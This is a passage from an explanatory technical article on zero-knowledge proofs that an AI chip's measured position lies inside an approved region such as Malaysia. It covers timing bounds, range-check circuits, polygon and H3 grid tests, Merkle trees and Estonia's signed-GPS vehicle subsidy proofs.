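# Zero-knowledge proofs that a chip's measured position lies inside an approved region

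## What is to be proved, and the concepts needed

A zero-knowledge proof of location is a cryptographic proof that a device is inside a stated region, which reveals nothing more precise about where the device is. In a typical case for AI chips, an operator has bought several thousand advanced chips on condition that they stay in Malaysia, and a regulator wants evidence that one of them is still there. The operator is willing to prove this but does not want to disclose which data center houses the chip, because competitors or anyone planning a break-in could use the address.

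The regulator's interest comes from US export controls, which have restricted China's supply of the most advanced AI chips since 2022. The main weakness of these controls is smuggling. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate of 100,000 controlled chips smuggled into China in a single year, with a plausible range of tens of thousands to a million. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to locate exported chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows facility inspections, company attestations or "ping-based" signals, meaning timed messages to the chip. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defense bill.

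In the Malaysian case, the operator is the prover, which holds the private measurements and makes the proof. The regulator is the verifier, and the approved region is Malaysia's territory, which both sides know. The proof must meet two requirements. If the chip is outside the approved region, the operator must be unable to produce a proof that the regulator accepts. If the chip is inside, the regulator must learn that and nothing else about its position. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. An inspector who reads serial numbers in the server hall can catch a false claim but also learns the address, and a letter from the operator keeps the address private but gives the regulator no way to catch a false claim.

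### How a timed message caps distance

GPS is a poor source for the position. Its signals often fail to reach inside a data center, and even a fairly unsophisticated adversary can fake them, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Most proposals for chips therefore rely on landmarks, which are servers at known positions that exchange timed messages with the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes an exchange in which the landmark sends a challenge over the internet, the chip signs a reply, and the landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

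A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the secret key computes a short value, the signature, from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this secret key produced the signature and that the message hasn't changed since. A chip's attestation key is a secret signing key, held in hardware, that identifies that particular chip.

Suppose the landmark's message leaves at time *s* and the reply arrives at time *r*. The round-trip time is *r* − *s*, which Abdou (2015), in *Internet Location Verification*, writes as the sum of two one-way delays, one out and one back. If no signal travels faster than *v*, the distance is at most *v* times the outward delay, and also at most *v* times the return delay. Adding the two inequalities and halving gives

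distance ≤ *v* × round-trip time / 2

Light in glass fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after a 4-millisecond round trip, the chip is at most 400 km away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, but not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. The 400 km circle also includes Singapore and part of Sumatra, so this measurement alone doesn't show that the chip is in Malaysia. To show that, the verifier needs circles from several landmarks, whose overlap is the feasible area.

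The formula gives only an upper limit on distance. Congestion, detours in the cable route and the time the chip takes to sign all lengthen the round trip, which makes the circle larger, but the chip is still inside it. An operator gains little by deliberately slowing the reply. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators treat a chip as being in a forbidden location if the timings cannot rule that out.

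Fast replies are more of a worry, because a signal that travels faster than the assumed speed *v* can make a chip seem closer than it is. Some geolocation methods set *v* below the speed of light in fiber, to fit the delays of ordinary internet traffic. This gives tighter circles, but an operator can then beat the assumed speed by renting a private fiber line. Radio signals through air are about 50% faster than signals in fiber, so setting *v* to the fiber speed isn't safe either. Only the speed of light in a vacuum, roughly 300 km per millisecond, is safe against every kind of link, and using it enlarges the circle in the example from 400 km to 600 km.

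The chip must also be unable to prepare its reply in advance. Abdou examined geolocation methods that relied on ordinary ping tools and found that an adversary could shorten the measured time at will, either by altering a timestamp inside the packet or by guessing the next request and answering before it arrived. In one of his tests, the adversary moved its apparent position 15,092 km, to within 71 km of its target. To prevent early answers, the landmark's message contains a nonce, a fresh random value that the chip must include in what it signs and cannot know before the message arrives. To prevent timestamp tampering, the landmark keeps its own record of the sending time.

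Signed statements about location predate the concern with AI chips. In 2009 Saroiu and Wolman, in *Enabling New Mobile Applications with Location Proofs*, proposed that Wi-Fi access points certify that a phone is nearby by signing a record of the phone's public key, the time and the access point's coordinates. Other designs put more weight on privacy. *Secure, Private Proofs of Location* describes a system that times signals to a local network while keeping the device's identity private, and user privacy is also a central aim of *VeriPlace*. *ProLoc* (2024) uses a weaker claim, that the device is within a given distance of a place rather than at it. Abdou points out that such systems need trusted wireless devices close to every user, which is manageable for a coffee shop but much harder across whole countries.

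### Hashes and commitments

Each timed exchange between a chip and a landmark produces signed data, called a latency record. The operator wants to keep this data secret but still commit to it, so that it cannot change the data later.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output, or recover an input from its output unless the input is easy to guess. Timings are easy to guess. A round-trip time below 100 milliseconds, recorded to the microsecond, has only 100,000 possible values. If the operator published a hash of that time alone, the regulator could hash every possible value in a fraction of a second and see which one matched.

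A commitment solves this by hashing a value *x* together with a long random number *r*. The prover picks *r* and publishes *C* = hash(*x*, *r*). The regulator cannot recover *x* from *C*, because it would have to guess *r* as well, and the prover cannot later pass off a different value as the one in *C*. The prover can open the commitment by disclosing *x* and *r*, or leave it closed and prove something about *x*.

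### A proof about a hidden number

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the hidden values, called the private inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Location Privacy via Accurate Floating-Point SNARKs*, by Ernstberger, Zhang and colleagues, uses such proofs to show that hidden coordinates fall inside a region, and sets out the three properties they need. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a dishonest prover cannot convince the verifier of a false statement, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the prover knows private inputs that satisfy the statement.

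The proofs are SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge). "Succinct" means that the proof's size and the work of checking it grow more slowly than the computation behind it. "Non-interactive" means that the prover makes the proof once and anyone can check it later without exchanging messages with the prover, which suits a regulator tracking many thousands of chips. "Argument" signals a small caveat, that soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power.

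To use a SNARK, a designer rewrites the statement as a circuit, a set of equations over a finite field. This field consists of the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a large prime (often around 254 bits long), and sums and products wrap around when they reach *p*. Each equation is called a constraint, and in one common format it can set the product of two sums of variables equal to a third sum. The number of constraints is the usual measure of the prover's work.

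Addition and multiplication fit this format well, but comparison does not, because numbers that wrap around have no natural order. For example, −1 and *p* − 1 are the same element. A proof therefore has to express "less than" another way, usually by breaking the numbers into bits.

Take a prover who wants to show that a hidden number *x* is below 100. The prover first writes *x* in binary with seven bits, *b*₀ to *b*₆, and supplies them as extra private inputs. Eight constraints check them:

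*b*ᵢ × (*b*ᵢ − 1) = 0, for each of the seven bits

*b*₀ + 2*b*₁ + 4*b*₂ + 8*b*₃ + 16*b*₄ + 32*b*₅ + 64*b*₆ = *x*

The upper line holds only if each *b*ᵢ is 0 or 1. With the sum below it, this shows that *x* lies between 0 and 127. To bring the limit down to 99, the prover does the same for the number 99 − *x*, with seven new bits *c*₀ to *c*₆ and eight more constraints:

*c*ᵢ × (*c*ᵢ − 1) = 0, for each of the seven bits

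*c*₀ + 2*c*₁ + 4*c*₂ + 8*c*₃ + 16*c*₄ + 32*c*₅ + 64*c*₆ = 99 − *x*

If *x* is 37, then 99 − *x* is 62, and both numbers fit in seven bits. If *x* is 105, then 99 − *x* is −6, which in the field is *p* − 6. That number is too large for seven bits, so the prover cannot fill in the *c* values. The *b* constraints are also needed, because without them a prover could use *x* = −5, for which 99 − *x* is 104 and fits in seven bits.

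One comparison takes only sixteen constraints, but a program that a processor runs in microseconds may contain a great many comparisons. Ernstberger and colleagues reduce the work with lookup arguments, in which the prover shows that a value appears in a table prepared in advance (here, the numbers 0 to 127) instead of checking its bits.

So far the proof is useless, because everybody knows some number below 100. To make the statement refer to a particular number, the prover publishes the commitment *C*, and the designer adds constraints that require *C* = hash(*x*, *r*). The public inputs, which the verifier sees, are now *C* and the limit. The private inputs are *x*, *r* and the fourteen bits. The statement is now "the number inside *C* is below 100". The hash will probably account for most of the proving work, since SHA-256 takes tens of thousands of constraints.

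A cap on a round-trip time has the same form. To show that a committed time is below 4,000 microseconds, which puts the chip within 400 km of the Singapore landmark, the prover needs twelve bits instead of the example's seven. The regulator learns that the time was under the cap, but not whether it was 0.4 or 3.9 milliseconds.

### Three questions to keep apart

Soundness ensures that the arithmetic is right, provided that the circuit expresses the condition the verifier intends. Designers can make small mistakes here, such as leaving out the *b* constraints above. Ernstberger and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a circuit rounds numbers differently from the mapping software it is meant to match, and an adversary can exploit the mismatch to make valid proofs of false statements.

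A proof that coordinates lie inside a region does not show that they came from a real measurement. A prover can type in the coordinates of a hotel in Kuala Lumpur and produce a valid proof that they lie in Malaysia. Ernstberger and colleagues concede that a malicious prover could falsify the location this way, and their performance measurements leave out the work of preventing it. The usual solution is to have the circuit also check a signature on the hidden data, either from a GPS device in a vehicle or from a chip and a landmark. Security then depends on protecting the signing key. O'Gara and colleagues warn that if an owner can read a chip's key and load it onto a second chip, the second chip can answer the landmarks from a permitted place while the first one works somewhere else. James Petrie, a compute security specialist quoted by AI Frontiers, says that Nvidia's documents place the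 key on the chip itself, where it is very hard to remove, though the article adds that a motivated actor may try anyway. Protecting the key matters because colluding devices that share all their secrets can defeat any position check built on ordinary messages alone, unless the designer adds further assumptions.

A zero-knowledge proof does not hide the timing measurements from anyone who saw them before the proof was made. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers that timing would not reveal exactly where a chip is, which is fair at a resolution of hundreds of kilometers. But regulators have reasons to want finer measurements. According to the IAPS study, detecting large clusters of chips would be impractical at a resolution coarser than several kilometers. A circle that small may well contain only one large data center, in which case anyone who has the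 timings effectively knows the chip's address.

In the systems now on offer, the operator is rarely the only party that sees the timings. Nvidia's optional location software, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, measures delays in communication with Nvidia's own servers. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center, recommends that a third party certified by the US export-control agency run the landmarks. A zero-knowledge proof could then hide the timings from the agency but not from the third party. If the agency ran the landmarks itself, the proof would hide nothing from it.

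## Testing a hidden coordinate against a polygon or a grid cell

The example above compares one hidden number with one limit. A position has two coordinates and a national border has many bends, so a proof of location also needs geometry. Some circuits test the point against the edges of a polygon drawn around the approved region. Others divide the map into cells and compute which cell contains the point. Both kinds start from a single pair of coordinates, such as a GPS reading, whereas landmark timings produce areas.

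### Polygons without dents

A polygon is convex if it has no dents. A point is inside a convex polygon exactly when it is on the inner side of every edge. To test one edge, go around the border counterclockwise, from one corner (*x*₁, *y*₁) to the next (*x*₂, *y*₂), and compute for the point (*x*, *y*)

(*x*₂ − *x*₁)(*y* − *y*₁) − (*y*₂ − *y*₁)(*x* − *x*₁)

The result is positive if the point is to the left of the edge, which is the inner side, negative if it is to the right, and zero if it is on the line.

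Take a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (8, 2) and (3, 9). For its three edges the formula simplifies to

8*y* − 2*x*

66 − 7*x* − 5*y*

9*x* − 3*y*

At (4, 4) these are 24, 18 and 24, all positive, so the point is inside. At (7, 6) they are 34, −13 and 45, and the negative value means the point is outside, beyond the edge joining (8, 2) and (3, 9).

In a circuit, each "not negative" becomes a range check, which shows that a number fits into a fixed number of bits. No point inside this triangle gives a value above 66, so seven bits are enough. All three values at (4, 4) fit, but at (7, 6) the middle value is −13, which wraps around to *p* − 13 and doesn't fit. Each range check takes eight constraints, as in the example with the number below 100, so the whole test takes 24. The multiplications add no constraints, because the corners are public and a constraint can include a hidden number multiplied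 by a fixed one. A real circuit would also range-check *x* and *y* to make sure they are ordinary map coordinates.

Developers can easily leave out the range check by mistake. *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs* (Ootani, 2026) describes a prototype in which the prover supplied the result of the comparison, 1 or 0, and no constraint checked it. A prover at any distance from the target could enter 1 and get a valid proof. According to Ootani, the same mistake recurs in projects written in Circom, a popular language for circuits. The range check needs few constraints. A circuit that tests the distance from one public point takes 474 in all, according to *Search-Bound Proximity Proofs* (2026).

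### Polygons with dents

Countries are not convex, and some, such as Malaysia, consist of separate parts. A designer can either cut the territory into convex pieces or use a test that works for any outline.

zkLocus, an open-source toolkit for the Mina blockchain, takes the approach of cutting. Its basic unit is the triangle, and developers can join proofs about several triangles with AND and OR. They can also prove that a point is outside a triangle. The toolkit uses recursive SNARKs, which are proofs that check other proofs, so a long chain of claims still ends in one short proof. An outline with 50 corners splits into 48 triangles, and the operator would have to show that the chip is in one of them. If the operator simply handed over the proof for the right triangle, the regulator would learn which triangle it was. The OR therefore has to hide which part is true. The zkLocus documentation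 doesn't say whether it does, and gives no constraint counts or proving times.

The edge-crossing test works on the whole polygon, without cutting it into pieces. It counts how many times a line running due east from the point crosses the border. Each crossing switches between inside and outside, and the far end of the line is outside, so an odd count means the point is inside. The test also works for regions with islands or enclaves.

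Babel and Sedlmeir (2023), in *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs*, wrote this test as a circuit. An edge counts as crossed if *y* lies between the heights of its two corners and the crossing is to the east of the point. The obvious formula for the position of the crossing contains a division by *y*₂ − *y*₁. Division is a problem in a finite field, where 7 divided by 2 is not 3.5 but some huge whole number. Multiplying both sides by *y*₂ − *y*₁ removes the division and leaves

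(*x* − *x*₁)(*y*₂ − *y*₁) < (*x*₂ − *x*₁)(*y* − *y*₁)

If the edge runs downward, *y*₂ − *y*₁ is negative and the inequality reverses, so the circuit must also account for the edge's direction.

In the triangle, the line east from (4, 4) can only meet the two edges that span the height 4. For the edge from (8, 2) to (3, 9), the left side is −28 and the right side is −10, so the inequality holds and the crossing is to the east. The edge from (3, 9) to (0, 0) runs downward, so the left side would have to be larger for the crossing to be to the east. The left side is −9 and the right side is 15, so this crossing is to the west. The count is one, so the point is inside, as the earlier test found.

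Babel and Sedlmeir use five comparisons per edge: two for the heights, one for the direction, and one each for the normal and the flipped inequality. Each comparison works on 64-bit numbers and takes about 64 constraints, so the five comparisons account for nearly all of the 333 constraints per edge. Since 64 bits have to hold the product of two coordinate differences, each coordinate gets about 31 bits, enough to place a point to within a couple of centimeters anywhere on Earth. As a demonstration, they represented Bavaria as a 50-corner polygon and proved that the home address in a digital ID card was inside it. The polygon test took 16,650 constraints, and they estimate it adds less than a second of proving time on a high-end phone.

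The number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of edges. An ordinary program could use the point's latitude to skip most of the border, but a circuit can't, because the designer fixes its equations before the point is known. A border with 1,000 corners would therefore take about 333,000 constraints. The circuit could use fewer if the designer knows the border in advance. The direction of every edge is then known too, and neighboring edges can share their height comparisons, so two comparisons per edge should be enough.

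The quality of the code matters at least as much as the number of corners. In *zk-geo-offline*, the developer niluferokay describes an edge-crossing circuit that uses about 100,000 constraints for only eight corners, or about 12,500 per corner. It takes 10 to 30 seconds in a web browser and under a second as a native program. The software is for people collecting environmental data in remote forests, who could be attacked if their positions became known. Forest boundaries can have hundreds of corners, so the software first simplifies them to eight. A regulator could simplify a national border in the same way, but the simplified outline would have to stay inside the real one, or the proof would accept some positions abroad.

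Both polygon tests treat the map as flat, which Ernstberger and colleagues consider a drawback of Babel and Sedlmeir's circuit. This is a small problem here, because the regulator can define the approved region by the latitudes and longitudes of its corners, joined by straight lines on the map. The test is then exact for that region. Only long edges, which bend on the globe, and regions that contain a pole or cross the 180° meridian would need special care.

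### The H3 grid

Ernstberger and colleagues use cells from H3 instead of a polygon. H3 is a grid system published by Uber that covers the globe with hexagons, plus the 12 pentagons needed to close the pattern. Its resolutions run from 0 to 15. Resolution 0 has 122 cells, and each finer resolution has cells with about one-seventh the area. A cell covers about 5 km² at resolution 7 and about one square meter at resolution 15.

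To find the cell for a latitude *θ* and a longitude *φ*, the H3 software places an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, around the globe and goes through four steps:

1. It converts the position to a point in three dimensions, with *x* = cos *φ* cos *θ*, *y* = sin *φ* cos *θ* and *z* = sin *θ*.
2. It computes the distance to the center of each face and picks the nearest face.
3. It projects the point onto that flat face, which gives a distance and a direction from the face's center, and multiplies the distance by √7 for every step of resolution.
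4. It rounds the result to the nearest hexagon center and describes it by three whole numbers *i*, *j* and *k*, counted along three axes that are 120 degrees apart.

### Why rounding matters

A circuit works with whole numbers, so designers often store fractions in fixed-point form, which means multiplying every number by a constant and rounding. With a constant of a million, 0.1234567 becomes 123,457. Fixed-point form works poorly for H3 because H3 multiplies small numbers by a very large one. At resolution 15 the factor is √7 to the 15th power, or about 2.2 million, which turns an error of one millionth into an error of more than two cell widths.

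Near the edge of a cell, a much smaller error can move the result into the neighboring cell. An honest prover may then be unable to prove that it is in the cell the H3 software reports, and a dishonest prover may be able to prove that it is in a cell it is not in. Using more digits reduces the problem but makes the numbers longer. If the constant is a trillion instead of a million, some intermediate results need 121 bits.

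Like a number in scientific notation, a floating-point number has a sign, a mantissa that holds the leading digits, and an exponent that places the point, so small and large numbers get the same relative precision. The mantissa has 23 stored bits in single precision and 52 in double precision. H3 and most other mapping software follow the IEEE 754 standard, which specifies exactly how to round each result. If a circuit follows the standard at the same precision, its basic operations give the same bits as the software.

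The difficulty is that floating-point arithmetic is full of comparisons and shifts, which are expensive in a circuit. To multiply two numbers, for example, the circuit has to add the exponents, multiply the mantissas, shift the product until its first bit is 1, and round it. Ernstberger and colleagues leave much of this work to the prover, who does it outside the circuit and supplies the answers as hints. A hint is an extra private input that the circuit does not trust but can check cheaply. Square roots are a good example. A processor typically finds them by repeated approximation, which would take many constraints. Here the prover supplies a whole number *n* as the root of *m*, and the circuit only checks that

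*n*² ≤ *m* < (*n* + 1)²

which takes two range checks. Lookup tables make the range checks cheaper still. Once many operations share the same tables, a multiplication costs 64 constraints in single precision and 88 in double. The authors checked their basic operations against a standard test library, with 46,464 cases for each operation on two numbers, and all of them passed.

### Removing sine and cosine

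IEEE 754 doesn't prescribe results for sines and cosines, and ordinary software approximates them with long polynomials. Evaluating those polynomials in a circuit would take a lot of computation and be hard to get exactly right, so Ernstberger and colleagues rearranged the calculation to avoid sines and cosines.

For the latitude *θ*, the prover computes four numbers outside the circuit and supplies them as hints: *a* = tan(*θ*/2), *s* = sin(*θ*/2), *c* = cos(*θ*/2) and *b* = sin *θ*. The circuit checks three equations:

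*s*² + *c*² = 1

*c* × *a* = *s*

2 × *s* × *c* = *b*

It then takes *b* as the sine and computes the cosine as *c*² − *s*². For a latitude of 60 degrees, *s* is 0.5 and *c* is about 0.866, which gives the correct sine of about 0.866 and cosine of 0.5. It handles the longitude the same way.

The projection onto the flat face contains more trigonometry. If *d* is the straight-line distance between the point and the center of the face, the software first computes the angle *r* = arccos(1 − *d*²/2) and then takes its tangent. The two functions largely cancel:

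tan *r* = √(*d*²(4 − *d*²)) / (2 − *d*²)

This leaves a few multiplications, one square root and one division. To find the direction from the face's center, the software computes an arctangent and then takes its sine and cosine. The circuit instead gets the sine and cosine from a ratio containing a square root.

None of the three equations, as printed in the paper, contains *θ*, so they show that the hints all belong to one angle but not which angle it is. This does no harm as long as the prover is free to choose the location anyway. If the latitude came from a signed record, the circuit would need another constraint to tie the hints to it, or the signer could sign the sines and cosines directly.

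### Accuracy and speed

Ernstberger and colleagues tested accuracy on 25,600 points generated with the H3 software. At each of H3's 16 resolutions, they chose 16 distances from the center of a cell toward its boundary and drew 100 random points at each distance. Each distance halves the remaining gap to the boundary, so the last points are extremely close to it, where rounding errors matter most.

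With a constant of one million, the fixed-point version often failed from resolution 3 onward and failed most tests from resolution 11. With a constant of one trillion, it failed only a few tests. Single precision began to fail often at resolution 7 and did badly at resolution 15. Double precision passed every test.

To measure speed, the authors compared their circuits with a baseline that uses fixed-point numbers and follows the original H3 steps, on a rented server with four virtual processors. They used two proof systems, Groth16 and Plonk. Groth16 proofs are very short, but every new circuit needs its own setup, in which the participants create a secret and must then destroy it, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Plonk can reuse one setup for many circuits.

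| Proof system | Circuit | Constraints | Proving time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Fixed-point baseline | 309,600 | 1.75 s | 517 MB |
| Groth16 | Single precision | 19,500 | 0.26 s | 249 MB |
| Groth16 | Double precision | 25,500 | 0.32 s | 247 MB |
| Plonk | Fixed-point baseline | 570,900 | 38.42 s | 1,654 MB |
| Plonk | Single precision | 55,500 | 2.19 s | 249 MB |
| Plonk | Double precision | 81,300 | 4.41 s | 247 MB |

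An Android phone with a mid-range processor was about as fast as the server, taking 0.256 seconds in single precision and 0.333 in double, both with Groth16. The verifier takes about 1.5 milliseconds to check a Groth16 proof of roughly 200 bytes. Double precision takes only 0.06 seconds longer on the server and passed all the tests, so there is little reason to use single precision for export controls.

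The sixteenfold saving over the baseline probably overstates the advantage of floating point, because the baseline approximates sines and arctangents inside the circuit and the new circuits avoid them. The paper gives no figures for a fixed-point circuit that also avoids them, so it is unclear how much of the saving comes from the number format and how much from avoiding the trigonometry.

Ernstberger and colleagues report 11.7 times fewer constraints than Babel and Sedlmeir's polygon method, but this figure covers only the last step, from flat coordinates to *i*, *j* and *k*. The complete H3 circuit has 25,500 constraints, more than the polygon circuit for Bavaria.

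### Keeping the cell hidden

The published H3 circuit does not do what the Malaysian operator needs, because it makes the cell public. The resolution and the cell's three numbers are public inputs, and the circuit's last step checks that the hidden coordinates lead to exactly these numbers. The developers intended this. *Proof of location without disclosing personal data* (2025), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, explains that users can choose to disclose that they are in a certain city, or in a certain park within it.

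That is a sensible choice for a phone app, but it works poorly for a chip. A cell of 5 km² may contain only one data center. A cell large enough to contain many would often cross a border, and the proof would then not show that the chip is in Malaysia.

The solution is to make the cell a private input and prove that it appears on a public list of approved cells. The regulator can prepare this list with ordinary mapping software. *Accelerating Point-in-Polygon Predicates via Algebraic Hash-Joins and Discrete Global Grids at Scale* (Juhasz, 2026) converts polygons to cells in a similar way to speed up database queries, without any cryptography. Malaysia has an area of about 330,000 km², so its list would have about 64,000 entries at resolution 7.

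Comparing the hidden cell with every entry would be wasteful. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the list so that a short calculation can show that an entry is on it. Suppose the list has four cells, A, B, C and D. The regulator hashes each cell, then hashes the results for A and B together, and those for C and D together. It then hashes these two results together to get a single value, the root, which it publishes with the list.

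If the chip is in cell C, the operator's private inputs include the cell, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. The circuit computes the cell from the coordinates, hashes it, combines the result with the hash of D and then with the joint hash of A and B, and checks that the final value equals the published root. The regulator sees only the root, which is the same whichever cell the chip is in. An operator whose chip is in a cell that isn't on the list would have to find different hashes that lead to the same root, which a good hash function makes infeasible. At every level, the circuit also needs an input specifying whether the current value goes on the left or the right. These inputs must be private too, because together they reveal the cell's place on the list.

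A Merkle tree for 64,000 cells has 16 levels. Poseidon, a hash function designed for use in circuits, needs a few hundred constraints per hash, so the tree would add roughly 4,000 constraints. With SHA-256 it would add several hundred thousand. Babel and Sedlmeir use Merkle trees in their circuits to show that an ID card is still valid, and note that proving time grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The Poseidon tree and the double-precision H3 circuit would together need about 30,000 constraints. A polygon circuit, at 333 constraints per edge, would reach that size at about 90 edges, so the list of cells needs fewer constraints than a polygon for a detailed border but more for a rough outline. The regulator can also change the list by publishing a new root, without a new circuit or a new Groth16 setup.

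The numbers *i*, *j* and *k* count from the center of one face of the icosahedron, so the same three numbers can occur on several faces. Each entry on the list should therefore include the face number, and the circuit would need to check it. The published version computes the face number but doesn't compare it with anything.

To avoid approving locations across the border, the regulator should list only cells that are entirely inside the country. At resolution 7, this excludes a strip up to about 3 km wide along the border. The exclusion could matter in Johor, which has many of Malaysia's data centers and is separated from Singapore by only a narrow strait. The regulator could narrow the strip by listing smaller cells near the border. The H3 circuit has the same number of constraints at every resolution, so the operator could keep the resolution private as well.

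### Newer and cheaper circuits

Devfolio's *ZK Shroud Arena* (2025) describes a hackathon game that seems to be the closest anyone has come to building a hidden-cell membership proof. Players must stay inside a safe zone made of H3 cells without revealing their positions. The circuit accepts up to 1,024 convex polygons with six corners each and uses about 42,000 constraints, and proving takes under a second. That is only about seven constraints per edge, too few for a separate range check on each one. Presumably the prover privately picks one polygon and shows that it belongs to the set, but the project description doesn't include this detail. The circuit treats each cell as a polygon, so it doesn't need to repeat the H3 conversion.

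*Spatial Discretization for Fine-Grain Zone Checks with STARKs* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a square grid and a public lookup table that holds one or more values for every cell. (STARKs are proofs that rely only on hash functions and need no secret setup.) In the simplest version, the table records whether the center of each cell is inside the zone. Another version marks a cell as inside if the zone covers at least half of it. A third stores the distance from each cell corner to the zone's boundary, negative inside and positive outside, and uses the values at the four corners around the hidden point to estimate that point's distance to the boundary.

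One test used 4,000 random points in a part of Beijing 2 km across, with 1,052 overlapping zones, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right for every zone. With a grid of 16 by 16 cells, the half-covered rule was right for about 1% of points and the distance method for about 61%. At 32 by 32, the figures were 12% and 70%. Checking a proof took about 1.4 times as long with the distance method. Larger grids hardly affected verification time but steeply increased proving time. Accuracy would be much higher for a single country, because few points are close to its border. However, the estimated distance can have the wrong sign near a bend in the border, so a regulator would have to require a safety margin.

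A square grid with cells of equal steps in latitude and longitude could avoid the H3 conversion, because each cell's number is the leading bits of the two coordinates. Splitting the coordinates into bits takes well under a hundred constraints, and the whole circuit, including the Merkle tree, would probably stay below 5,000. It would not need sines or floating-point numbers. Ernstberger and colleagues prefer H3 partly because the cells of such a grid get narrower toward the poles, but this makes no difference to a list of cells in Malaysia.

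*Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supports double-precision floating-point arithmetic and shrinks the circuits for some neural-network functions by up to three orders of magnitude. Nobody appears to have applied its method to H3 yet, and the gain there may be smaller because the H3 circuit already omits its most computationally demanding functions.

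At 0.32 seconds per proof, one small server could make location proofs for 5,000 chips in under half an hour, so speed is not the main obstacle.

### Coordinates that the prover can make up

None of these circuits would stop an operator from entering the coordinates of the hotel in Kuala Lumpur. The Devfolio project assumes that nobody fakes the GPS signal and that the proof comes from trusted hardware, such as a sealed box in a rental car. In the Bavarian example, the coordinates come from an ID card signed by its issuer, and zkLocus can also require a signature from an outside source.

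Ernstberger and colleagues suggest three possible sources of genuine coordinates but did not build any of them. One is Apple's "Find My" network, in which passing iPhones report the encrypted position of a lost device. The prover would show that it decrypted several reports correctly and combined them into a position. However, the reports locate a Bluetooth transmitter, so an operator could leave the transmitter in Malaysia and move the chip elsewhere.

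Another source is a web service that estimates a position from nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi networks, with a third party confirming that the answer came from the service. But the user's device sends the service the list of nearby networks, so the operator could submit a list recorded at another site.

The remaining option is satellite navigation with signed messages, which Europe's Galileo system has introduced. Checking one such signature would take about 4 million constraints, over 150 times as many as the double-precision H3 circuit. An accomplice could also receive the genuine signal in one place and forward it to a prover in another, which the paper describes as an unsolved problem.

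## Signed GPS trails: the Estonian vehicle proofs

If the verifier accepts only coordinates signed by a trusted device, the prover can no longer make them up. Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company, has built such a prototype for cars. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-of-Location Protocols for Vehicle Subsidies and Taxation Compliance* (Bogdanov, Brito and colleagues, 2025) describes how the owner of an electric car can prove, without disclosing any of the trips, that it was driven mostly in Estonia.

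In 2019, Estonia introduced a subsidy of up to €5,000 for buyers of electric cars who drove at least 80,000 km within four years, with at least 80% of that distance in Estonia. (In 2023 the rule was loosened to require only that they use the car mostly in Estonia.) Buyers could show that they met the rule through regular reports or a commercial GPS tracking service, but a tracking service collects far more data than the rule requires. According to *Bringing Zero Knowledge Proofs to the Masses*, an article by Galois, the US company that supplied the proof software, four samples of time and location are enough to single out 95% of people.

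In this system the car owner is the prover, the subsidy office is the verifier and Estonia is the approved region.

### From the tracker to the proof

The system works as follows:

1. A GPS tracker in the car records a position every 30 seconds while the car is in use.
2. The tracker converts each latitude and longitude to *x* and *y* on a flat map, the Estonian national grid.
3. It fills up the list of points to a fixed length by repeating the last point.
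4. It hashes the list with Poseidon and signs the hash with a secret key.
5. It sends the list and the signature to the owner's phone over Bluetooth. Nobody else receives the list.
6. The phone sends the hash and the signature to the subsidy office, which checks the signature with the tracker's public key.
7. The phone proves to the office's server that it holds a list with this hash, and that the list meets the subsidy rule.

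The hash links the last two steps. If the owner changed a single coordinate, the list would have a different hash and the tracker's signature would no longer match. The office checks the signature directly, so the circuit doesn't need to. This saves a lot of work when a signature takes many constraints to express, such as the Galileo signature, which would take about 4 million.

The flat map keeps sines and cosines out of the circuit, which works only with planar coordinates. The signed hash covers these coordinates too, so the conversion has to happen before the tracker signs. A circuit has a fixed size, so the designer must choose a maximum number of points in advance. The filling in step 3 hides how many hours the owner drove, which the length of the list would otherwise reveal. The repeated points are zero meters apart, so they add nothing to the mileage.

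Poseidon matters more here than in the Merkle tree because there is much more data to hash. A year of driving for an hour a day gives 43,800 points. If each Poseidon hash takes in one point, hashing the whole list takes roughly 10 million constraints. SHA-256 would need well over 100 million. Cybernetica could choose Poseidon because it built the tracker.

The tracker doesn't apply the subsidy rule, so the government could change the rule without updating any devices. But the circuit takes no times as input, so the proof doesn't show when the driving took place. To enforce the four-year limit, the office would also need something like a date that the tracker signs along with the hash.

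Cybernetica's circuit computes a rule over thousands of hidden points. Wu, Liu and colleagues describe a simpler design, first presented in 2020, in *Blockchain Based Zero-Knowledge Proof of Location in IoT* (2024). A wireless access point checks that a user is nearby and puts a hash of the user's location certificate on a blockchain. The user can later prove that the certificate matches the hash and choose which parts of it to disclose. Their circuit has no test for a region, so if the user hides everything, the proof shows only that somebody was near one of the network's access points.

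### Five circles for a country

Bogdanov and colleagues approximate Estonia by five overlapping circles. A point (*x*, *y*) is inside a circle with center (*u*, *v*) and radius *r* if

(*x* − *u*)² + (*y* − *v*)² ≤ *r*²

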